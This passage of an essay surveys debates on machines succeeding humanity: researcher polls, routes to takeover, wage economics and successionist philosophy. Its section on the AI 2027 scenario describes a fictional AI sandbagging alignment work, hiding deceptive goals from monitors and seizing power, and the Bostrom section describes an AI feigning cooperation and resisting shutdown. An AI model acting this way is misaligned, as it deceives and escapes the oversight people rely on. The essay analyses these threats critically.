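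Recent surveys suggest that researchers disagree even about the current state of AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 26% said recursive self-improvement already exists, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that at least matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said AGI had arrived, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. People who know the same systems can't disagree this much over facts alone, so many of them must be applying the definitions differently.

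### Twenty-five interviews about automated research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and what that would look like, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules might follow.

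Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers arrive faster. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only six raised the loss of human jobs or relevance.

Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. One doctoral student said even experts with decades of experience struggle with this.

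Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they had seen firsthand how earlier objections failed. Academics described a culture in which someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Some participants also attributed the split to believers being more likely to join the companies, and to the companies' need to impress investors.

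Participants also disagreed about secrecy. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for themselves. By a stricter count in the results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, and a fifth expected public release. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort answers for some of these counts, and one author developed the categories alone, so small differences between the numbers mean little.

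The sample wasn't random, since ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and others had already published on self-improvement. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. They also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some skeptics may have changed their minds since.

### Would people accept replacement?

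There is little data on whether people would find it acceptable for machines to replace humanity. Most surveys ask when machines will reach some level of ability or how likely a catastrophe is. The answers don't show whether respondents would welcome the outcome, since a successionist and someone horrified by succession could both put the chance of human disempowerment at 50%.

The closest questions concern whether to build the technology at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces one from a survey by Severin Field: "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The answers were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Someone who answers "never" presumably rejects replacement by AGI. The other answers reveal little about views on replacement, because someone might want AGI soon as a tool under human control.

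Support for a slowdown is similarly ambiguous. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. These researchers may want to prevent succession, or they may only want more time to make AI safe. In the Cybernews poll, nearly half of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but the question did not cover whether humans would still be in charge.

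A better survey question would specify whether people survive, whether they chose the change, and what kind of minds take over. Someone might welcome machines that carried on human culture after a long and voluntary transition, but reject a takeover by machines that cared nothing for that culture.

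## How machines could come to replace people

How succession came about would partly determine whether people survived it and whether they had chosen it. A machine that outthinks everyone still has no money, weapons or legal authority unless people give it these things or it takes them. Most accounts of how intelligent machines could gain power describe one of four routes.

| Route | How machines gain power | What has to be true | What is left of humans | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
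|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | AI systems take control against people's wishes | Their goals conflict with ours, and they are strong enough to win | Possibly nobody | No, but one would make it much easier |
| Competition | Firms, armies and governments that use machines beat those that use people | Machines do the work better or more cheaply, and no rule stops the replacement | People with little influence, who could be rich or poor | No |
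| Handover | People deliberately transfer decisions to machines | People trust machines to serve them | People living under machine management | No |
| Merger | People join with machines | The technology arrives in time, and the human part still matters | Something partly human, and everyone who did not merge | No, and one could leave people behind |

### Seizure

A machine could have a reason to seize power without hating anyone. Bostrom combined his orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals help with almost any final goal.

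Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate fewer if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More computers would help, so it also has a reason to acquire energy and raw materials. People could interfere, and they occupy a planet that the machine could turn into computers.

Giving an AI a modest goal might not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using resources and has nothing better to do with them, it never has a reason to stop checking.

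Good behavior isn't conclusive evidence that a machine is safe. If a machine's goal is to compute digits of pi, cooperating with people may be the best way to get more digits while they can still shut it down. The machine would then behave well only as long as that remained true.

Bostrom's argument is strongest for an agent with no serious rivals. He acknowledged that an agent with equally powerful competitors might find that expansion takes too many resources, or that others already own everything worth having. Such an agent might even make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trade with it.

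The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would tend to protect their desires and keep their options open, but found no general tendency to pursue the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that this gives Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. But developers train AI systems to succeed at long and difficult tasks instead of giving them random goals, and systems that gather information and resources often do better at such tasks.

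### The darker ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings from the AI Futures Project, things go wrong because of how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains an AI system called Agent-4 to do AI research. OpenBrain's written rules require honesty, but the training mostly rewards results, so Agent-4 ends up with drives to do impressive research and gain knowledge and power.

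OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this in autumn 2027. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when the team adds random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But all the evidence is indirect, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

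In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is a superb adviser, and politicians almost always accept its recommendations. It manages the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced. It also convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries put AI in charge of new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

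In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help everyone flourish, but the AIs design it to serve their own interests. People live on a luxurious basic income until mid-2030, when the growing robot economy needs the land they live on. Consensus-1 then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It stores scans of the victims' brains, and later there are bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves.

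In the *AI 2027* scenario, the machines gain most of their power before they attack anyone. People give them weapons, factories and political influence, mostly because they fear a rival country, but also because they wrongly trust the machines. The scenario puts people's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, when the economy is booming and the killing is still two and a half years away.

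The story also depends on an intelligence explosion. Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so half a year gives it roughly a century of thinking time. If progress were slower, engineers would have more time to test each system, and other companies would probably have comparable systems. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. Rival AIs might protect people by exposing one another, but in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs find it easier to make a deal than to fight, despite their different goals.

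The scenario presents this outcome as one of two possible endings. In the other, the committee sees the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down. Engineers cut off communication between copies of Agent-4, question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the other steps. Someone who predicts extinction, for example, has to explain why no scattered group of people would survive. Several AI agents exceeded their instructions in 2026, but those incidents don't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, were trying to gain power or could have kept it.

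The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, doubts that a superintelligence would have a motive to replace people. Machines work best in a cold vacuum and have all of space to expand into, so he sees no reason for them to fight over a wet planet. He adds that people already cheaply mine the minerals and build the chips and power stations that machines need. But people are useful to machines only until robots can do this work for less, and machines would start on Earth, where all the factories are. Stock also says that a superintelligence that tired of people could wait a century, until they relied on it for everything, and then turn itself off.

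### Competition

Competition could displace people even if no AI plans to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution, even of nonliving things, requires only variation, a way to pass on traits, and traits that affect how widely something spreads. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers make many versions and build on the ones that do well.

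Hendrycks expects this process to favor selfish traits, which he defines as those that increase AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which summarizes the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because people lose some control over the systems even though they get a better product.

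The argument shows that something will spread, but what spreads depends on who selects. Dog breeders, for example, have produced animals much more obedient than wolves. Companies also have a strong reason to reject AI systems that ignore instructions, because customers don't want them. Selection becomes more dangerous when nobody can tell an obedient system from one that only appears obedient, or when machines start deciding which machines to use.

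In a 2026 lecture published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, described how machines might come to replace people. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the money and run the factories, all better than people could, even with AI's help. Human managers would then only slow the company down. If an AI can make a decision in ten minutes but has to wait a day for a manager's approval, a rival without managers can make 144 decisions in the same time. Each firm therefore has a good reason to remove its managers, even if its owners don't want people to lose power and its machines don't rebel. Eventually the market may serve machines at least as much as people.

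Ball thinks many people in the industry privately consider this outcome inevitable. He rejects it, but he admits it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside vastly more capable machines.

His example depends on human involvement being useless, which is a stronger condition than machines being better. It may be worth waiting for a manager who corrects one in a hundred of the machine's decisions, if mistakes are expensive enough. Customers, insurers or courts may also insist that a person be responsible.

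Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to all of society. People control institutions directly when they vote or choose what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it can't mistreat all of them for long. A company needs workers. Stories and beliefs spread only if people repeat them. When AI does the work, controls the weapons and produces much of the culture, this dependence disappears, even if elections continue.

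Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing power in any one area weakens people's power in the others. This would make it harder for people to use their remaining power in one area to protect themselves in another, for instance by voting for limits on automation. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and voters who get their information from AI may not ask for limits.

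The first people to lose their jobs would probably lose them to other people who use AI assistants, rather than to machines working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that these pairings of people and assistants could begin the replacement of people by machines. For example, a newspaper's reporters might let an assistant shape their opinions as well as their sentences. If the newspaper beat its competitors because it was faster, more of the news would express values that the reporters would not have chosen on their own, even though people still held all the jobs.

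*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, while in real societies people also resist by striking, forming parties, boycotting products and changing their minds about what a technology means. The paper cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared technology to an open door because an invention makes something possible, but people decide whether to use it. The paper also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval long before the AI exists.

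People would probably resist losing power, but they might not succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and armies can refuse orders because rulers need soldiers. As machines took over these jobs, people would lose that leverage. They would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when they had lost little and the danger was easiest to dismiss. By the time nearly everyone saw the problem, refusing to work or fight might do little to hurt employers or rulers.

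Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only when they lose their influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. Even extensive delegation would not be enough on its own. A country that lets machines run its railways has lost very little if it can replace the machines.

Machines could replace people without an intelligence explosion. The writer Magnus Vinding notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could come to dominate over many decades or even centuries. He adds that even rapid progress might be spread across a whole economy of machines, with no single system in charge.

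### When an hour of work costs 50 cents

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson works out in detail what competition would do to wages if the first cheap human-level AI consisted of "ems", software copies of particular human brains. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, typically running at 1,000 times human speed. Many would exist for only a few hours, to finish one task.

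Employers could copy a skilled em as easily as an unskilled one, so skill would stop being scarce. Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* quotes Hanson's rule that the wage would equal the cost of running the em, plus its share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to make ems compete for the job. For example, suppose the hardware costs 40 cents an hour. If 10,000 copies share a $1 million training cost and each works 2,000 hours, training adds 5 cents an hour. With another 5 cents to attract applicants, an em would earn 50 cents an hour.

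Hanson's rule assumes that enough ems agree to be copied and that they don't organize to avoid competing with one another, according to an extract from his book on Econlib. Ordinary AI systems don't have to agree to anything, so they could lower wages at least as easily.

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a law firm can rent a machine for $1 an hour. In an hour, the machine can do filing that would take a person two hours, or legal research that would take a person a hundred. The machine is better at both, but its advantage is much smaller in filing. If the firm has only one machine, it should use the machine for research and pay someone to do the filing. An hour of the person's work saves half an hour of machine time, which could be worth a great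 deal while machines are scarce.

But once the firm can rent as many machines as it wants, half an hour of machine time costs 50 cents. The firm will still hire a person to file for 45 cents, but not for 60. Comparative advantage guarantees the person useful work, but not a living wage. At 50 cents an hour, someone who worked 60 hours a week for 50 weeks would earn $1,500 a year. If the machine became ten times cheaper, that would fall to $150.

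Cheap machines would make many products cheaper too, so $1,500 might buy more than it does now. That would help less with food and housing, which need land and energy. Machines need both as well, and the supply of land is fixed. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that such limits will matter most once technological progress slows. Its guess is that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

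Wages might rise before they fall. As long as some necessary tasks still need people, automating the rest makes the work people still do more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path in which wages climb and then collapse as machines take over the remaining tasks. Rising pay early on would therefore be poor evidence that people's wages were safe.

### Living without wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to collapse wages but make most people much richer, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this conclusion. Their reasoning is sound for people who own shares or land, but someone who owns nothing needs help from a government or from other people.

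Hanson also expects humans to be rich as a group, although they would all have to retire. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

Owning capital might preserve people's comfort better than their power. Suppose people own half the world's capital, and machine-run firms with no human owners hold the rest. All capital earns 10% a year. People spend half their earnings and reinvest the rest, while the firms reinvest everything. After 50 years, people are about eleven times richer, but their share of the world's capital has fallen to about 9%.

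A law requiring every firm to have human owners would prevent this, at least formally. Governments could also require human directors or forbid machines to own property. Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could raise the pay of ems, but warns that they could put places that pass them at a disadvantage. An international agreement would remove that disadvantage, but it would not ensure that human owners understood what their firms were doing. Owners who didn't could end up like Kokotajlo's child king, with a title but little control.

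Governments could also tax machines and give the money to people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, acknowledges the danger that a state might stop caring about its citizens once it no longer depended on their work. It compares this to states that depend on oil, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman are desperately poor. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. These two countries illustrate the risk of relative disempowerment better than the risk of poverty. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has kept its citizens rich and powerful. This supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax early, while governments still need people.

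Finally, some customers will want a human even if a machine is better. People watch human athletes although cars are faster, and many would choose a human priest or nanny. The 50-cent limit doesn't apply to such work, because a machine isn't a substitute at any price. But most of this demand comes from other people. They can support a large economy of human services if they have income from shares or taxes, but otherwise that economy will run short of money, as Moravec expected.

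### Merger

In a handover, people put machines in charge because they expect them to decide better, not because a rival forces them to, as in competition. Merger is meant to avoid the choice between people and machines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "probably our best-case scenario" in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, has nothing left to do once that software is running.

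Altman used "merge" to mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media were directing people's attention. But only a physical connection could plausibly prevent the conflict he feared, because friendship with a chatbot leaves two separate minds. In 2025 The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported that his brain-interface company was valued at $850 million before its full launch.

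The main objection to merging with machines is that the human part would soon add almost nothing. Suppose a person's brain and implant each do half the thinking. If the implant's power doubles every year and the brain stays the same, the brain does less than 0.1% of the thinking after ten years. If the implant also has to wait for the brain, the merged person is like Ball's company with a human manager who only causes delays, and would lose to competitors who bypassed the brain.

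This complicates Ball's suggestion, in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, that merging people with machines could help humans keep control of the world.

Defenders of merger can answer that the brain doesn't need to do much of the thinking as long as it sets the aims, as a client does when a lawyer drafts a will. This would preserve human purpose only if the implant reliably did what the brain wanted, so merger would depend on alignment, the same problem that a separate machine presents. Minsky's plan to replace the brain piece by piece avoids the objection because no slow biological part would remain.

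Merger could also create the conflict it is supposed to prevent, between people who merge and people who don't. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* asks who would own the computers that run uploaded minds, and predicts that the very rich would keep everyone else out. It offers no real evidence for that prediction, and many technologies that began as luxuries became cheap. But even free implants would leave out everyone who refused them. The article also argues that minds without bodies that can share memories and never age would be a new species. On that view, uploaded minds would replace humanity rather than continue it.

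Surgeons also can't test a brain implant as quickly as a company can test software. So in an intelligence explosion, AI might be far ahead before people had implants worth using, unless the AI designed them and people trusted it to do so.

### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks that some form of succession is certain. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that four things make it so:

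1. Humanity has no government or organization that can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Machine succession is inevitable only if people never coordinate to prevent it. Even without a world government, countries can sometimes agree to forbid one thing while disagreeing about others. In 1987, governments with very different views of the world agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was easier than limiting AI would be, because industry could develop substitutes and nobody expected the chemicals to help win wars.

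It seems likely that researchers will build human-level AI eventually, whether or not they understand it. Sutton told Patel that language models are the wrong approach because they imitate people and don't learn from experience. Yet developers have used these models to build systems that prove major theorems, though they can't explain in detail how the systems do it. This makes powerful AI more likely than Sutton's premise requires, but it weakens his case for optimism, which rests partly on people understanding designed intelligence and so being able to change it.

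Human intelligence is unlikely to be the maximum, so researchers who build AI at that level can probably build something more intelligent. Whether they do depends on whether Sutton is right about coordination. If governments could agree to stop, superintelligence would be possible but not inevitable.

The claim that intelligence brings power is the least secure. It fits the history of humans and other animals fairly well, though humans also owe their position to language and cooperation. But the most intelligent people don't usually run governments or own the most land, because power within human societies also depends on laws, loyalty, inheritance and force. This doesn't refute Sutton, since the gap between a superintelligence and a person could be much larger than any gap between people, but calling succession inevitable still requires an argument. Machines might have a reason to seek power,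 as Bostrom's thesis implies, and competition might give people a reason to hand it over, but neither is certain.

Power also comes in degrees. Vinding points out that a democratic government is mostly in power but can't do whatever it likes, and machines might have similarly limited power. They could also control enormous resources on someone else's behalf, as a fund manager does. Sutton's four premises don't cover whose aims the machines would pursue, so they support at most the power claim, not the purpose claim.

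His conclusion is also broad, because he predicts succession to either AI or "augmented humans" and sets no date. A world run by people with brain implants in the year 3000 would fit his prediction. Patel accepted all four premises but replied that they allow very different futures. He said that a Russian who wanted change under the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering.

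Sutton wants any change to be voluntary, but he also thinks people should recognize how little control they have over the long-term future. The second view could help make his prediction come true. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Voters and officials who are sure that machines will take over no matter what people do have little reason to spend years negotiating a treaty to prevent it.

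## Whether being succeeded by machines would be a loss

Richard Sutton thinks people should both expect machine succession and welcome it. Even if succession were certain, it would not follow that it is good. Most people regard death as a loss even though it is certain.

Successionists mainly argue that machines would be our descendants, that they would be the next stage in the universe's progress, or that a world of machines could contain far more well-being than ours does. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Few successionists propose killing anyone.

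### Machines as descendants

Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children", and Sutton makes the same comparison. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. He complained that people who discuss AI assume they should be able to control it. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

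The comparison with parents and children supports giving up the button much better than accepting extinction. Good parents let their children go their own way and hope to be outlived by them, but nobody thinks they must let one child kill them or its siblings.

Hanson (2026), in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, argues that AIs are literally our descendants. As he states the general theory of natural selection, a thing's descendants are the later, similar things that it causes to exist, for example through genes or culture, and that tend to cause more of the same. This definition is so broad that it technically includes the motion of pebbles knocked forward by a kicked pebble, and novels inspired by a similar novel. Hanson therefore ranks descendants by how much they inherit from us, how much they need our support, how little they hurt our other descendants, and how likely they are to spread.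 He thinks advanced AIs rank highly because they are absorbing as much of human culture as they can. He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

Some readers replied that people care about particular individuals, and about humanity because its members share things like a capacity for human experience. These readers said people rarely care about descendants as such. One pointed out that applying the same word to children and AIs gives nobody a reason to feel the same about both.

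The readers are right. Evolved creatures may tend to indulge their descendants, but that doesn't show that they should. And if novels and pebbles can be descendants, being one can't matter much by itself. The moral argument depends on Hanson's ranking, and part of that ranking counts against succession, because human children are our descendants too and machines that displaced them would hurt them.

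How much machines inherit from us still seems relevant. *Why I am not a successionist* compares human evolution from apes with an imaginary history in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The essay treats this as a different kind of process from evolution, however admirable the llamas are. But the llamas owe almost nothing to chimp culture, whereas language models learn from human writing. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a researcher at a major AI company who would accept human extinction because he thought the human spirit would live on in machines that had learned from our text. A library would also preserve the text, so if machines would be a greater comfort, that is probably because we imagine they could enjoy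 what they had read.

Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues more modestly that such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue after we die. Someone who spends forty years on a cure for cancer, for example, does so partly for people who are not yet born. But human grandchildren already provide such an afterlife, so the argument supports creating artificial offspring alongside humans, and supports succession only if no one would otherwise come after us. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that exception. It supports trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but not choosing one merely because it was better than us.

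### Cosmic progress and the worthy successor

Another argument is that if life is moving toward greater freedom to change itself, humans are a stage on the way. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, sets out the case in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, using the physicist Max Tegmark's three stages of life. Trees and insects can change little except through slow genetic evolution. People can also learn and pass on what they know, but they can't redesign their bodies. Machines could change both their software and their hardware.

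The British philosopher Nick Land sees capitalism as uniquely suited to ending the human species and creating an artificial superintelligence, according to Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which discusses an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê. Lê traces Land's philosophy to an attack on human narcissism. On this view, we should stop treating reality as if it revolved around us, because everyone dies and none of our values will truly survive.

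Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, are more cheerful. The movement's founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. Samuel quotes him as saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The obvious reply is that something isn't good just because evolution produced it. Evolution produced the malaria parasite, and a tumor often changes faster than the healthy tissue around it. Land's starting point makes successionism even harder to justify. If the universe is indifferent to humans, it is indifferent to machines too, and we have no reason to speed up succession for its sake. Samuel similarly argues that value is always value to someone and doesn't come from a cosmic point of view.

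Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, avoids part of this problem by not accepting just any successor. He hosts talks and interviews about the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) describes one gathering of about 100 people in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel attended another at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. When a former member of Congress said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

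Faggella requires a worthy successor to have two traits:

- Consciousness, so that the successor has experiences of its own.
- Autopoiesis, a biologist's word for a system's ability to maintain and rebuild itself. Faggella uses it for the ability to keep developing and to discover new kinds of value.

Both are hard to judge. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes an AI system that would maintain and construct itself in a minimal sense, and argues that engineers could design standard AI systems this way. A very dull program might therefore pass the biologist's version of the test. Faggella's richer version excludes such a program, but someone would have to decide which new kinds of value count, and humans would be judging a mind that is supposed to be far wiser than they are.

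At the New York symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further than we can, he asked, shouldn't we let it? But a torch can light another torch without going out. The analogy supports sending conscious machines to other stars without implying that humanity should disappear, unless people would get in the way or use up things that machines need. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Faggella interviewed for his podcast, The Trajectory, uses "worthy successor" to mean a wiser civilization in which AI tools help people think more clearly, rather than a replacement for humanity.

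In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit proposes why successionism appeals to people. Those who build AI while believing it could be disastrous feel a tension, so ideas that relieve it tend to spread among them. Successionism relieves it by letting them see their work as heroic and its outcome as good. Like Geraci's comparison of futurists with ancient prophets, this explanation is a reason to put less weight on AI researchers' support for successionism, but it doesn't show that successionism is wrong.

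### Would a world of machines be better?

Extinction Bounties, a website that collects statements it considers hostile to humanity's survival, quotes the biologist Michael Levin as urging people to get over the fear of being "edged out". He wants them to ask which beings deserve to inherit the future and so raise the overall value of the universe. This argument only requires comparing the value of two possible worlds, and doesn't assume that the universe has a plan.

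Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful version of the argument. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and the decline of old age.

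He then starts from most people's belief that it is wrong to make our own lives a little better by doing far greater harm to future generations. This is harder to explain than it looks. If we burn all the world's coal, people will move to different places, meet different partners and have different children. The people who inherit the damaged climate would never have existed otherwise, so we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong, apparently because we would be choosing a future with worse lives in it.

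Shiller argues that if we accept this, we can't easily deny that we should also make future lives much better when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if different beings will live those lives. If the land and energy that support one human life could support ten artificial lives, each twice as good, using them that way would produce twenty times as much well-being. Shiller concludes that we should let humanity die out and use the resources to support artificial lives instead.

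His proposal rules out force and suicide, and he says nobody should lose the right to have human children. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. Humanity could shrink over many generations. If each generation were half the size of the one before, it would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to get from 8 billion people to the last one.

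Shiller answers three objections:

- Our imperfections make life meaningful. Shiller replies that engineers could give artificial beings whichever imperfections improve a life, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery.
- Medicine could perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start again than to repair bodies and brains that nobody designed to be repaired. Human bodies would also still need a lot of food and space.
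- Humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller expects that designed beings could vary far more than humans do. If preserving our species does matter, he says, a token number of people in small communities would be enough.

The interests of people now alive are a harder problem for Shiller. Many people care about having children and grandchildren, or about the survival of their language or religion, more than almost anything else. He says that the last humans could live in comfort, with their artificial offspring for company. That would console some of them. But his principle requires only that the loss be small compared with the benefit, and almost any loss to us looks small next to twenty times the well-being for thousands of generations. The principle therefore gives living people little protection, and they depend instead on his separate refusal to use force.

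Shiller argues only for voluntary replacement, so even if he is right, his argument doesn't justify a company building machines that will displace people who never agreed to it. Nor does it support the plan of a biologist Samuel met at drinks after the New York symposium. The biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution and ours, and he expected only a select group of people to make the transition.

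Critics also doubt that one good thing can simply replace another. Someone who offered to exchange your daughter for a happier girl would misunderstand what your daughter means to you. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if this happens more slowly and produces less total value. Shiller answers that attachment to our own kind also leads to biases in favor of our own race or sex. He can also answer that his plan takes nobody's daughter away. It only affects who will exist later, and nobody is attached to a particular person who might be born in 2300. The objection is stronger for things that outlast individuals, such as languages, traditions and places. People already love these, and succession would remove the communities that keep them going.

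Adding up well-being also has consequences that many people will reject. Shiller considers replacing all animal life on Earth about as plausible as replacing humanity, because artificial lives could be so much better than those of wild animals. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel asks whether some future beings might matter more than we do, as we think a human matters more than a frog. If moral importance depends on how much happiness a being can feel, a being with an enormous capacity for happiness, which philosophers call a utility monster, could have a claim to nearly everything. The machines that replaced us would then have to make way for any machine that could feel more happiness than they could.

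A successionist can avoid this by not maximizing anything. In a comment on *Alignment and succession*, a reader imagines that people might find a future version of Claude so compassionate and poetic that they would rather the world belonged to such minds. But that preference has no more authority than someone else's preference for humans.

Shiller says that skeptics can treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They can deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognize them, insist that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little. He regards the last as an extreme view with few supporters.

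The argument also assumes that humans and machines would compete for the same resources, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes any replacement of humanity, agrees with Shiller that they would. Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) contrasts the replacement view, that a superior species should take our place, with the coexistence view, that it should live alongside us. Torres considers lasting coexistence totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to such beings and would use up things they wanted. Torres also dislikes the word "successionism" because it draws attention to people who want newly built AI to displace us and away from people who want to become enhanced or uploaded beings, who Torres expects would displace everyone else. Torres's earlier Truthdig article, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, distinguishes both groups from pessimists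 and radical environmentalists who want humans to disappear without a successor.

Torres is right that merging with machines could end ordinary human life as surely as a takeover. The claim that coexistence must fail is weaker. People pay for national parks and support retired workers without needing either to be productive. Powerful machines might support us in the same way if their aims or their laws required it.

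### A rich civilization with nobody in it

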